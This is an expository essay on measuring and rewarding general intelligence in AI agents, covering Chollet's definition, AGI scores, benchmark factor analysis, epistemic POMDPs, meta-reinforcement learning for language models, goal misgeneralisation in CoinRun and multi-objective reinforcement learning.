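François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) changes what we measure in each environment. It defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and takes into account a system's priors (the knowledge and structure it has before it starts to learn), its experience and how hard it is to generalise to the tasks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed at which a system acquires skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed.

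Suppose two agents both score 0.9 in a new environment, one after an hour of practice and the other after a thousand hours. An ordinary score ranks them equally, while Chollet's measure ranks the faster learner higher, provided it did not start with more relevant knowledge. This guards against developers achieving a high score just by training an agent enough on similar tasks, which is possible with every other score in this section.

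*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* notes that the definition's terms can be quantified in different ways, and the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions what "efficiency" means in it. For instance, it is hard to say how many hours of practice equal one built-in rule of geometry, and the answer affects which agent looks more efficient.

The phrase "over a scope of tasks" again raises the question of which environments count. Chollet proposes comparing general AI with human intelligence and testing it on a similar set of prior knowledge. His ARC-AGI benchmarks use abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

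### Separating generality from capability

A score can also hide the difference between how much an agent can do and how evenly it can do it. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed measuring the two separately. They plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve. The more steeply the curve falls, the higher the generality, so a perfectly general agent solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

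Suppose two agents face tasks at ten levels of difficulty. The first solves every task at levels 1 to 5 and none above. The second solves half of the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5, but the first is far more general, because the second fails at half of the easiest tasks while solving half of the hardest. On this view, a weak agent can be very general, as a simple animal may be if it copes with everything in its limited environment.

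If we measure capability and generality separately, we don't have to decide how much capability to give up for generality until we combine the two numbers into a single reward. The method also needs a scale of difficulty, and a task that is hard for people may be easy for a machine. Changing the scale can change a system's classification from specialist to generalist.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and weights each at 10%. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. GPT-5 gets all 10 points for mathematics and all 10 for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

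The equal weights are meant to favour breadth, but Hendrycks and colleagues say other weights could be reasonable. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If the three memory abilities counted for 20% each instead, it would score 44%. The distance to AGI therefore depends heavily on the weights. Any positive weights would still rank GPT-5 above GPT-4, because GPT-5 Pareto-dominates it, scoring at least as high in all ten abilities and higher in seven.

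Another objection is to adding up the scores at all. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system earns nine points for scoring 90% on processing speed even if it can retain nothing new. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that an AI scoring 90% on their own measure but lacking long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

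Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ,

average(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more and high scores compensate for them less. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores). Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1.

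| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published 57%.)

This is a reasonable response to amnesia, and it would change the result in the running example. With equal weights, A, B and C beat D by 0.5 to 0.45 at p = 1, but at p = 0.5 they score 0.43 and D wins. Besides the weights, the designer now has to choose either p or a range of p to average over.

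The exact percentages deserve little trust. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. GPT-5 scores zero on one of the ten abilities, and raising the floor to one thousandth would raise its geometric mean from 16% to about 31%. GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark, and Fourati notes that 24% is closer to those results than 58% is, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by accident.

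### Fitting one scale to many benchmarks

The Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI takes a more statistical approach. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. It uses item-response theory, which educators developed for exams, to give each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty. The higher a model's ability is relative to a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

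According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, the index covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 sets its scale. The choice of those two numbers is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The choice of benchmarks matters more, because a model gets no credit for being good at something no benchmark covers.

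The method also assumes that each model has a single ability, so the index alone cannot show that models differ along a single dimension. In the running example, if scores in all three environments depend equally strongly on ability, the method puts A, B and C at the same level and D slightly below. It treats everything that distinguishes the specialists as error.

### What a common factor shows

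Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how benchmark scores vary together. In human intelligence tests, people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical summary of this pattern *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models released up to 2025. All 28 pairings of eight benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in human tests.

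If models that are better at one thing are usually better at everything, most sensible weights will produce similar rankings, which helps anyone who wants a single number. But the weights matter a lot in the running example, because the correlation between any two environments is −0.5 among the three specialists.

Part of the 90% reflects progress, since newer models are better at nearly everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor explained 77%, and the average correlation was 0.71. That correlation is still strong, but if scores follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks correlated at 0.71 put a random pair of models in opposite orders about a quarter of the time. So when people choose between two rival models of the same age, the weights given to the benchmarks may well determine which model scores higher.

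The factor may also be getting weaker. It explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the next six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories specialising in different ways. However, each figure is based on only seven models, and the data do not confirm a second factor.

Krakauer further argues that the common factor hides trade-offs, because 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks turn negative once he removes it. Most of this effect follows arithmetically from removing the factor. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so the remaining correlations must average about −0.25. Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pattern among these correlations is more informative. Scores on difficult mathematics and science are still positively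 correlated, as are scores on simple arithmetic and coding.

Even a very strong common factor would not show that models have one true ranking. As Krakauer explains, the factor may come from a shared mechanism or merely from shared training data, and we cannot tell which from the correlations alone. The factor also depends on which tests are included, much as an average changes when tasks are duplicated. In the five-benchmark analysis, the coding test's loading on the factor was 0.45, about the same as the other tests'. In an analysis with a sixth benchmark, a harder test of general knowledge, the coding test's loading was only 0.20, although this analysis also covered fewer models (9 instead of 19).

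The common factor gives most weight to whatever the chosen benchmarks have in common, so a large share in it does not make an ability important. None of the five benchmarks tests long-term memory storage, so that ability has no weight in the factor, although Hendrycks and colleagues consider it perhaps the most significant bottleneck to AGI.

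## Can success in unseen environments serve as a training signal?

Suppose everyone agrees on the weights, so each agent has one true overall score across the whole family of environments. We still have to measure that score to train on it. An agent can learn from an environment only if it receives a reward there, and after that the environment is no longer new to it. A developer who adds the held-out environments to the training set will probably get better results on them, but can no longer use them to tell whether the agent generalises.

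This problem does not arise if a program can generate a new environment for every episode. Each return then measures how the agent performs in an environment before it has learned from it. The average of these returns estimates the agent's score across all the environments the program can generate. Procgen could supply levels in this way, but researchers usually limit training to 200 levels to study what happens when environments are scarce.

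Outside games, environments are usually scarce. A hospital has records of a limited number of patients, and the robot chef can practise in only so many kitchens.

### What a limited sample leaves open

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), work out what the best agent would do with a limited sample of environments. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows the right enclosure. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so a standard algorithm teaches it to rely on the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows, although this was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

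The new map does show where the otters are. The robot's difficulty is that many rules for reading maps fit the training zoos equally well and disagree about new ones. Ghosh and colleagues treat the correct rule as a hidden fact and construct a new decision problem around it:

1. Before training, give each way the world might work a probability. These probabilities are the prior.
2. Update them using the training environments, so that worlds that conflict with the evidence drop out. The result is the posterior.
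3. At the start of each imagined episode, draw a world from the posterior and put the agent in it without revealing which one it is.
4. Score the agent by its average return over such episodes.

A problem in which the agent can't observe everything relevant is called a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. The score of a policy π is

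J(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J(π, M),

where D is the evidence from training, M is a possible world, and J(π, M) is the policy's expected return in that world. They prove that J(π) equals the policy's expected return at test time if the true world comes from the prior.

A single number can therefore measure success in unseen environments using only the training data and a prior. It is a weighted sum of expected returns, which an ordinary reward can express. But someone has to choose the prior, just as someone had to choose the weights before. Legg and Hutter's universal weights could serve as a prior, but nobody can compute them.

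### A guessing game with numbers

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a game in which an agent sees a small picture of clothing and guesses which of ten labels it has. A correct guess ends the episode with no penalty. A wrong guess loses the agent one point, and it guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Since the picture doesn't change between guesses, the agent repeats its first guess every time.

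Suppose the evidence from training suggests that a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1.

| Strategy | Return if shirt | Return if coat | Return if dress | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess shirt | 0 | −20 | −20 | −8.0 |
| Guess at random each time, with fixed probabilities | −1.1 | −2.0 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| Guess shirt, then coat, then dress | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

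The random strategy here guesses shirt, coat and dress with probabilities of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. These are proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes them the best choice for an agent without memory if we ignore the 20-guess limit. The process of elimination in the last row is the best strategy overall.

In the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues compared the DQN agent with one that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that worked by elimination. All three did equally well in training, but the DQN agent did worst on new pictures. Once an agent has learned a training picture's label, it can guess correctly at once and score 0 with any of the three strategies, so the training reward does not favour elimination. Ghosh (2021), in a blog post also called *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, describes the same failure in mazes, where an agent that wrongly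 walks into a wall keeps walking into it.

The game satisfies Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality, because giving the correct label is the best policy for every picture. Meeting this principle removes trade-offs for an agent that knows how to read its observations, but an agent that has seen only some of the pictures still has to hedge.

Hedging sometimes means choosing an action that is not the best in any possible world. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* gives an example with two equally likely worlds. One action earns 1 point per step in world A and loses 2 in world B, a second action does the reverse, and a third earns nothing in either. An agent without memory should always choose the third, because each of the others loses half a point per step on average. Combining the policies that are best in each world could never produce this policy.

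A policy that is best in almost every possible world can also be a bad choice. If an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of possible worlds and loses 200 per step in the other 1%, always taking it loses 1.01 points per step on average. Tossing a coin between that action and doing nothing loses half as much.

### Approximating the unknown environments

For a video game, nobody can calculate the full posterior. Ghosh and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation called LEEP, which trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training levels:

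1. Draw four samples from the training levels, with replacement. With 200 levels, each sample leaves out about 37% of them on average.
2. Train one policy on each sample with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Combine the policies by giving each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.
4. Throughout training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined one.

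The penalty discourages behaviour that works only on the levels in one sample. The training signal therefore favours policies that should generalise, even though it uses no held-out levels.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games, with 200 training levels and five runs per game. On held-out levels, LEEP did better than PPO in maze, heist and dodgeball, and about as well in bigfish. With only 50 training levels in maze, PPO's held-out score fell below that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. Training four policies without the penalty also improved on PPO in maze, but by less than LEEP did, so the benefit didn't come only from having more policies.

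These results support the theory, though only for four games, and Ghosh and colleagues call the approximation crude. LEEP's policies also use only the current observation. They can hedge by acting at random when their choices differ, but they have no memory of what has failed, which the best strategy in the guessing game requires.

### Rewarding an agent for learning

If doing well in a new environment requires learning from mistakes, we can reward learning directly. Meta-reinforcement learning, which gives an agent several episodes in each environment, does this with two nested loops. The agent learns in the inner loop, and the outer loop adjusts how it learns so that it earns more reward in future inner loops.

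Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, state the objective in a form that we can write as

J(φ) = Σ p(M) · E[G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N | φ, M].

Here φ stands for the settings that govern learning, p(M) is the probability of environment M, and G₁ to G_N are the returns from N episodes in M. As before, we can leave the early episodes out of the sum.

J(φ) is a single number, and we can implement it with an ordinary reward. We treat the N episodes as one long episode in which the first random event selects the environment, and give the agent its usual rewards. So for any distribution of environments that we can sample from, we can reward an agent for learning quickly in an environment drawn from it. This refutes the strongest version of the claim, that no single number can reward generalisation.

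But the objective is defined for a given distribution, p(M), so success in environments to which p(M) assigns no probability doesn't count towards it. In *why don’t we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?*, the blogger lydianottingham (2025) recommends meta-reinforcement learning for economically useful tasks, but concedes that it "won't give us off-manifold performance", meaning performance on tasks unlike those in training.

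Pappalardo and colleagues' experiment illustrates this limit. Their outer loop trained a network to give rewards that would help a simulated robot arm learn. In each inner loop, a new policy learned from scratch using these rewards for 4,000 steps. After training on variations of one task, such as closing a door in different positions, the network helped just as much on new variations. The policies also did better than policies trained on hand-designed rewards. When the researchers trained the network on ten kinds of task and tested it on five others, success rates were considerably lower on the new kinds.

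The experiment also needed a lot of interaction data. Each outer update adjusted the reward network once and used data from 30 inner loops, a total of 120,000 steps.

Later results on MetaWorld, the same collection of robot tasks, are mixed. Grigsby and colleagues report nearly perfect results on variations of six single tasks, but their method failed on five held-out tasks after training on the other 45. It could still learn to reach a hidden target in all 50 environments, so it could respond to a new reward but couldn't learn new skills. *METTA* (2026) reports a success rate up to about 40% higher than other methods on held-out kinds of task, but this doesn't by itself show that the agent usually succeeds.

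A learned rule for learning might transfer further than a learned policy. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, report that their learned rule worked in environments entirely different from those it was trained in, and sometimes outperformed human-designed algorithms. But Pappalardo and colleagues also learned a training signal rather than a policy, and theirs transferred poorly to new kinds of task.

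### Language models that learn from failed attempts

Since 2025, several groups have applied the method to language models. During the inner loop, the model learns by reading a record of its earlier attempts, while its weights stay fixed.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small model up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection on what went wrong and tried again from the same starting point. The training objective multiplied rewards by 0.6 for each earlier attempt, so a success was worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, ignoring discounting within an attempt. The table compares this method with the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tested. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

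| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Meta, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | Meta, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

The model trained to learn from failure did better within three attempts on every task, but worse on the first attempt in two of them. The best discount between attempts varied by task, so designers have another weight to choose. A discount of 0.6 worked well for Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 for MineSweeper. Training took about twice as long because the attempts have to run one after another.

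Jiang and colleagues also trained the model on four kinds of household task in a text-based simulation and tested it on two others. It succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training, and on 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. These are large improvements, but the new tasks were similar to the old ones, which included heating an object and moving a single one.

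Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to less similar tasks in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained a model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The reward was the number of successes in three episodes. They ignored each game's own points so that games with large scores wouldn't dominate training.

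| Success rate in the third episode | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In Mastermind, ordinary training on the other five games made the model slightly worse, while rewarding it over several episodes more than doubled its success rate. This is good evidence that an outer reward can teach a way of learning that carries over to a new game. However, the test covered only two games, and both require the player to work out something hidden from feedback, as several of the training games do. The model had also been trained on a lot of varied text beforehand, which may have helped.

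Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, report strong generalisation to unseen opponents, which is probably an easier test than an unseen game.

Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, varied how much the test differed from training. Their model played ten games in a row that shared a hidden pattern. In one number-guessing game, for instance, the answer was supposedly anywhere from 1 to 1,000 but was always either 137 or 793. The training reward was the total over all ten games, so discovering the pattern early increased it. Training raised total reward by an average of 99% on the patterns used in training, 55% on new patterns in the same games and 14% in new games.

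These averages cover different sets of games, but Mittal and colleagues' results also allow a closer comparison. For each of four games, the next table compares a model that trained on all four games with one that trained only on the other three.

| Total reward over ten games | Untrained model | Trained on the other three games | Trained on all four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
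| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Secretary | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

In the secretary game, the player sees candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each. The average gain is about 14% when the game is new to the model and 111% when the model trained on it. Most of what the model learned was therefore specific to the games it was rewarded on. Even the 14% may not all come from learning how to learn, because Mittal and colleagues didn't compare this model with one that had ordinary training on the same three games.

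### What happens when developers reuse a held-out set

Developers can also use results from held-out environments to guide training without letting the agent learn in them. The evolutionary method described earlier does this by adjusting an agent's reward according to the agent's scores in validation environments. But with repeated use of the same environments, the search begins to favour agents that happen to do well in them.

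Luck alone can make this effect large. Suppose 1,000 agents would each succeed in half of all environments, and we test all of them on the same 100. If their successes are independent, the best agent will probably score about 0.66. Choosing that agent would seem to improve the score by 0.16, but it would score about 0.5 in 100 new environments. With 10,000 validation environments instead of 100, the best agent would score only about 0.52, so a larger set delays the problem.

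Choosing which version of a model to report can have the same effect. When Lin and colleagues compared models of different sizes, they reported the version of each with the best third-episode success rate during training, apparently measured on the two test games. Their figures in the table above don't have this problem, because they come from the version at the end of training.

The usual solution is to keep a third set of environments for a final test, as the XLand team did. This set stays reliable only if its results don't influence training, so developers can use it to test whether an agent generalises but not to reward the agent for generalising. To keep rewarding success in unseen environments, they need a continuing supply of new ones.

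### Two aims with the same reward

Even an unlimited supply of new environments may not be enough if they all share a feature the designer overlooked. CoinRun, a Procgen platform game, rewards the agent for reaching a coin that is always at the far right of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on this game and then moved the coin. The agents could still get past obstacles and enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

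An agent that aims for the coin and one that aims for the end of the level can earn the same reward in every training level and in every new level from the same generator, so both can have a generalisation gap of zero. More levels from that generator can't distinguish the two aims, and neither can a meta-reinforcement learning objective that samples only from them.

Levels with the coin somewhere else do distinguish them. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agents became more likely to go for it. But a designer has to realise that the coin's position matters before adding such levels, and ordinary training may give them little weight if they are rare. Some researchers therefore propose training to minimise worst-case regret instead.

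If a careful agent has never seen such a level and its prior allows for both possible goals, the epistemic POMDP suggests that it should collect the coin on its way and, if the episode continues, go on to the end of the level. This earns the reward whichever goal is correct. Ordinary training gives the agent no reason to learn this policy, because a detour to the coin has never increased its reward.

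## Does keeping several rewards separate help an agent generalise?

Many familiar rewards are sums of several objectives. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its usual reward is 1.5 times the robot's forward speed, plus a bonus for not falling, minus a very small penalty for effort. Someone fixed these weights before training, and the agent receives only the total.

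In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a vector reward at each step, which is a list with one number for each objective. A policy's expected return is therefore also a list, and usually no policy is best on every objective. *MO-Playground* (2026), a paper on training robots, explains that the aim is therefore to find the set of policies that no other policy dominates, rather than a single best one. Suppose the robot chef has learned three ways of cooking, with separate returns for speed and care.

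| Policy | Speed | Care | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Careful | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.6 |

None of the three dominates another, so the chef keeps them all, and the user chooses one later by specifying the weights. Training a separate policy for every possible set of weights would be slow, so many methods train one network that takes the weights as an extra input.

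The numbers in a vector reward measure different objectives within one environment, so separating them doesn't provide a way to compare performance in different environments. Teoh and colleagues offer two definitions of success for a multi-objective generalist. The first is finding the policy with the highest average return across environments for each set of weights on the objectives. Computing that average still requires a probability for each environment. The second is finding every policy that is undominated in at least one environment. In the running example, where each environment has a single score, those policies are A, B and C but not D, and the definition doesn't determine which of the three to use in a new environment. If vector rewards help with generalisation, it must be because they help agents learn or adapt.

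### What an agent can adapt to

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that keeping rewards separate helps agents adapt. The paper replies to the "reward is enough" hypothesis that maximising a scalar reward can produce every ability we associate with intelligence. The researchers accept that an agent with a scalar reward may cope with new situations while its goal stays the same. But if the goal changes, they argue, the agent "has no basis for adapting its behaviour", because it has only observed the old reward.

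In the chef example, with weights of 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for care, returns of 9 for speed and 2 for care add up to 7.6, but so do returns of 7 and 10. If a new user prefers weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the first pair is worth 3.4 and the second 9.4. An agent that recorded only the total can't tell the two pairs apart, but one that recorded both returns can rescore all its past experience for the new user.

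Defenders of the hypothesis had anticipated part of this objection, writing that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". It can, but this doesn't answer the point about adapting, since an agent given a sum with fixed weights still can't observe the separate rewards. A better reply is to vary the weights. We can draw new weights for each episode, show them to the agent and reward it with the weighted sum. The agent still receives one number at each step, but learns to respond to different weights. Many multi-objective methods train in much this way. So the argument applies to an agent that has learned from one fixed weighting, not to every agent that learns from scalar rewards. The practical advantage of a vector is that the agent can reuse the same experience for many sets of weights.

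A vector reward also prepares an agent only for the objectives it includes. A chef trained with separate rewards for speed and care is no better prepared for a user who wants quiet than one trained on a single reward. A vector would not have solved the problem in CoinRun either, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. If the game had given one reward for the coin and another for reaching the end, the agent would have received both together in every training level and could not have learned which event produced which reward.

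Agents can also prepare for new goals without any reward. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes methods in which an agent explores an environment and learns where different ways of behaving lead. When someone later supplies a reward function, the method applies it to stored experience and computes a short list of numbers that selects a suitable policy, with no further practice. This works in principle for any reward function, so Chen and colleagues describe multi-objective learning as a special case.

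In practice, a reward-free algorithm did poorly when applied directly to multi-objective tasks, possibly because it spent too little time in the states that mattered for those tasks. A version that used the vector reward to guide exploration, and added a loss based on it, did much better than leading multi-objective methods on a range of standard tasks. Knowing how an environment works can therefore give an agent a basis for adapting, but it also helps to know which objectives are likely to matter.

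### Six domains and eight algorithms

All of this concerns new goals in a familiar environment. Teoh and colleagues say earlier research on multi-objective learning concentrated on fixed environments, so they built a benchmark in which the environment changes. It has six domains, each a family of related environments. They tested eight multi-objective algorithms with five random seeds each, although not every algorithm could run in every domain.

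| Domain | Objectives | What varies | Algorithms tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Landing, stability, fuel for two kinds of engine | Gravity, wind, engine power, starting point | 6 | 0.66 |
| Hopper | Speed, torso height, energy | Body masses, joint damping, friction | 7 | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | Speed, energy | Body masses, joint damping | 6 | 0.41 |
| LavaGrid | Avoiding lava, saving time | Layout of the maze, value of each goal | 5 | 0.37 |
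| HalfCheetah | Speed, energy | Body masses, friction | 6 | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros | Progress, coins, game score | Stage of the game | 3 | 0.07 |

The score compares a generalist with specialists that trained in one environment each. For two objectives, we can calculate it as follows:

1. Rescale each objective so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values among the best known trade-offs in that environment.
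2. Plot each of the generalist's policies as a point and draw a rectangle from the origin to it.
3. Measure the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. This area is the normalised hypervolume (with three objectives, it is a volume).
4. Divide it by the area for the best known trade-offs, which usually come from the specialists.

Suppose the specialists' policies are at (0, 1), (0.8, 0.8) and (1, 0), which cover an area of 0.64. A generalist with policies at (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) covers 0.32, half as much, so it scores 0.5. A generalist that matched the specialists' trade-offs would score 1. The figures in the table average the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of unusually good or bad runs.

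During training, the environment changed at random after every episode. The test environments mostly used values at the edges of the training ranges, so they were difficult, but the agents could have met them in training. The exception was one Mario stage that the researchers kept out of training. It combined visual features of three other stages, yet the agents achieved almost nothing there, which suggests that they had memorised the training stages.

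Teoh and colleagues tried to follow Irpan and Song's principle that one policy should be able to do well in every environment. In the four physical simulations, where the agent can't see friction or gravity directly, they also gave the agent its two previous observations and actions. If two steps are too few to work out the friction, part of the shortfall comes from what the agents could observe rather than how they learned. The researchers also had too little computing power to tune the algorithms thoroughly.

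A score of 0.07 doesn't mean that an agent earned 7% of the available reward. The paper's second measure compares the generalist's weighted returns with the specialists', averaged over many sets of weights. On that measure, the best agents reached 0.47 in Mario but only 0.06 in LavaGrid, where the hypervolume score was 0.37. Researchers who keep objectives separate in training still have to combine them to report a result, and the formula they use affects which domain looks hardest.

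The LavaGrid score also makes the agents look better than they are. In one maze, a specialist took efficient routes to the three goals, while a generalist wandered at random until it found them.

One likely cause of the low scores is the archive of undominated policies that several algorithms keep during training. Discarding a dominated policy is safe when there is only one environment. When the environment changes between episodes, a policy that earned 50 points on easy ground can displace one that earned 30 on difficult ground, even if no policy could do better than the second on that ground. Teoh and colleagues warn that the archive fills up with policies for easy or generously scored environments.

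### Beating an agent on its own reward

In Hopper, several multi-objective agents beat SAC, a standard algorithm, by large margins on the domain's usual scalar reward, even though only SAC had trained on it. Teoh and colleagues calculated what each multi-objective agent's policies would have earned under that reward and recorded the highest figure in each of six test environments. They gave SAC as many runs as there were policies and took its best result too. In the other domains, the leading multi-objective agents often did better than SAC or about as well.

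For one of the successful algorithms, the paper lists the weights behind the best result in three environments.

| Environment | Forward speed | Torso height | Control cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Slippery | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

On ordinary ground, the best policy leaned forward and covered more distance. On a slippery floor, where leaning is dangerous, the best policy kept the robot upright. The hard environment combined a slippery floor with unbalanced body masses and loose joints. Teoh and colleagues attribute success there to an emphasis on torso height and low control cost, but the weights support only the emphasis on control cost, since torso height had a lower weight than on the slippery floor. SAC learned one way of moving for all the environments and failed in the worst conditions.

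The multi-objective agents had a reward for torso height and SAC didn't, so their advantage may come from this extra information and not from keeping the objectives separate. Singh, Lewis and Barto's simulated creature was fitter when its reward penalised thirst, even though thirst didn't count towards its fitness score. A scalar reward that included torso height might also have helped SAC to stay upright, but the experiment doesn't test this.

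### Is there a weighting that works everywhere?

A scalarisation function turns a vector reward into one number, for example by taking a weighted sum. Teoh and colleagues conclude that there may be "no universal scalarization function" that performs best in every environment, but their evidence supports a narrower claim.

The researchers chose the best policy for each test environment after seeing how all the policies performed there. A deployed robot would have to be told or detect that the floor was slippery before it could use the right weights. Giving SAC the same number of runs equalises the number of attempts but not their variety, because SAC's runs all pursue the same goal and differ mainly by chance, while the multi-objective policies are designed to weight the rewards differently.

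Having several policies to choose from can by itself produce a large advantage. Suppose a fast policy earns 100 on a dry floor and 20 on a slippery one, and an upright policy earns 60 on both. Each averages 60 over the two floors, but choosing the better policy for each floor averages 80. An agent that could sense the floor might also average 80 by learning, from the scalar reward alone, to run on the dry floor and stay upright on the slippery one. A fairer test would have the multi-objective agent choose its own weights from what it observes, then compare it with SAC in environments that were not used to choose them.

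The comparison also scored agents by a single number, Hopper's scalar reward. On that measure, no multi-objective agent can beat a policy that earns the most possible reward in every environment, and the principle of unchanged optimality requires that such a policy exist. SAC failed to find it, so the result is about what to train on and leaves open whether a single number can express the goal.

Probably no fixed weights on speed, torso height and control cost would train the best policy for every floor. But the weights could depend on the floor, and the reward would still be a single number at each step. The designer would then have to know which weights suit each floor, and a set of varied policies may be a practical way to find out.

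### New preferences and new environments

Later work suggests that multi-objective agents adapt to new preferences more easily than to new environments. In *One Model for All* (2026), which is mainly about language models, a single model controlled a simulated fisherman who could fish or gather wood. Its results stayed close to whatever balance the user asked for, but the environment never changed.

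Results on new environments are weaker. In *BEAVER*, Liu, Umenberger and Chen (2025) tested a multi-objective agent that controls heating and cooling, with separate rewards for comfort and energy cost. They trained it either in one building or in buildings with varied wall insulation, then tested it in five others. After training in one building, its hypervolume in the third test building was about 10% below its average in the other four. Training on varied buildings raised the hypervolume in that building only from 84.9 million to 85.9 million. In another test, an agent trained in a warm marine climate did about as well in only one of five new climates.

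However, Liu and colleagues report the raw hypervolume without comparing it with that of specialists, so a low figure may mean that a building is hard for any agent to keep comfortable. They also don't compare their agents with single-objective ones, so the study can't show whether separate rewards improved or worsened generalisation.

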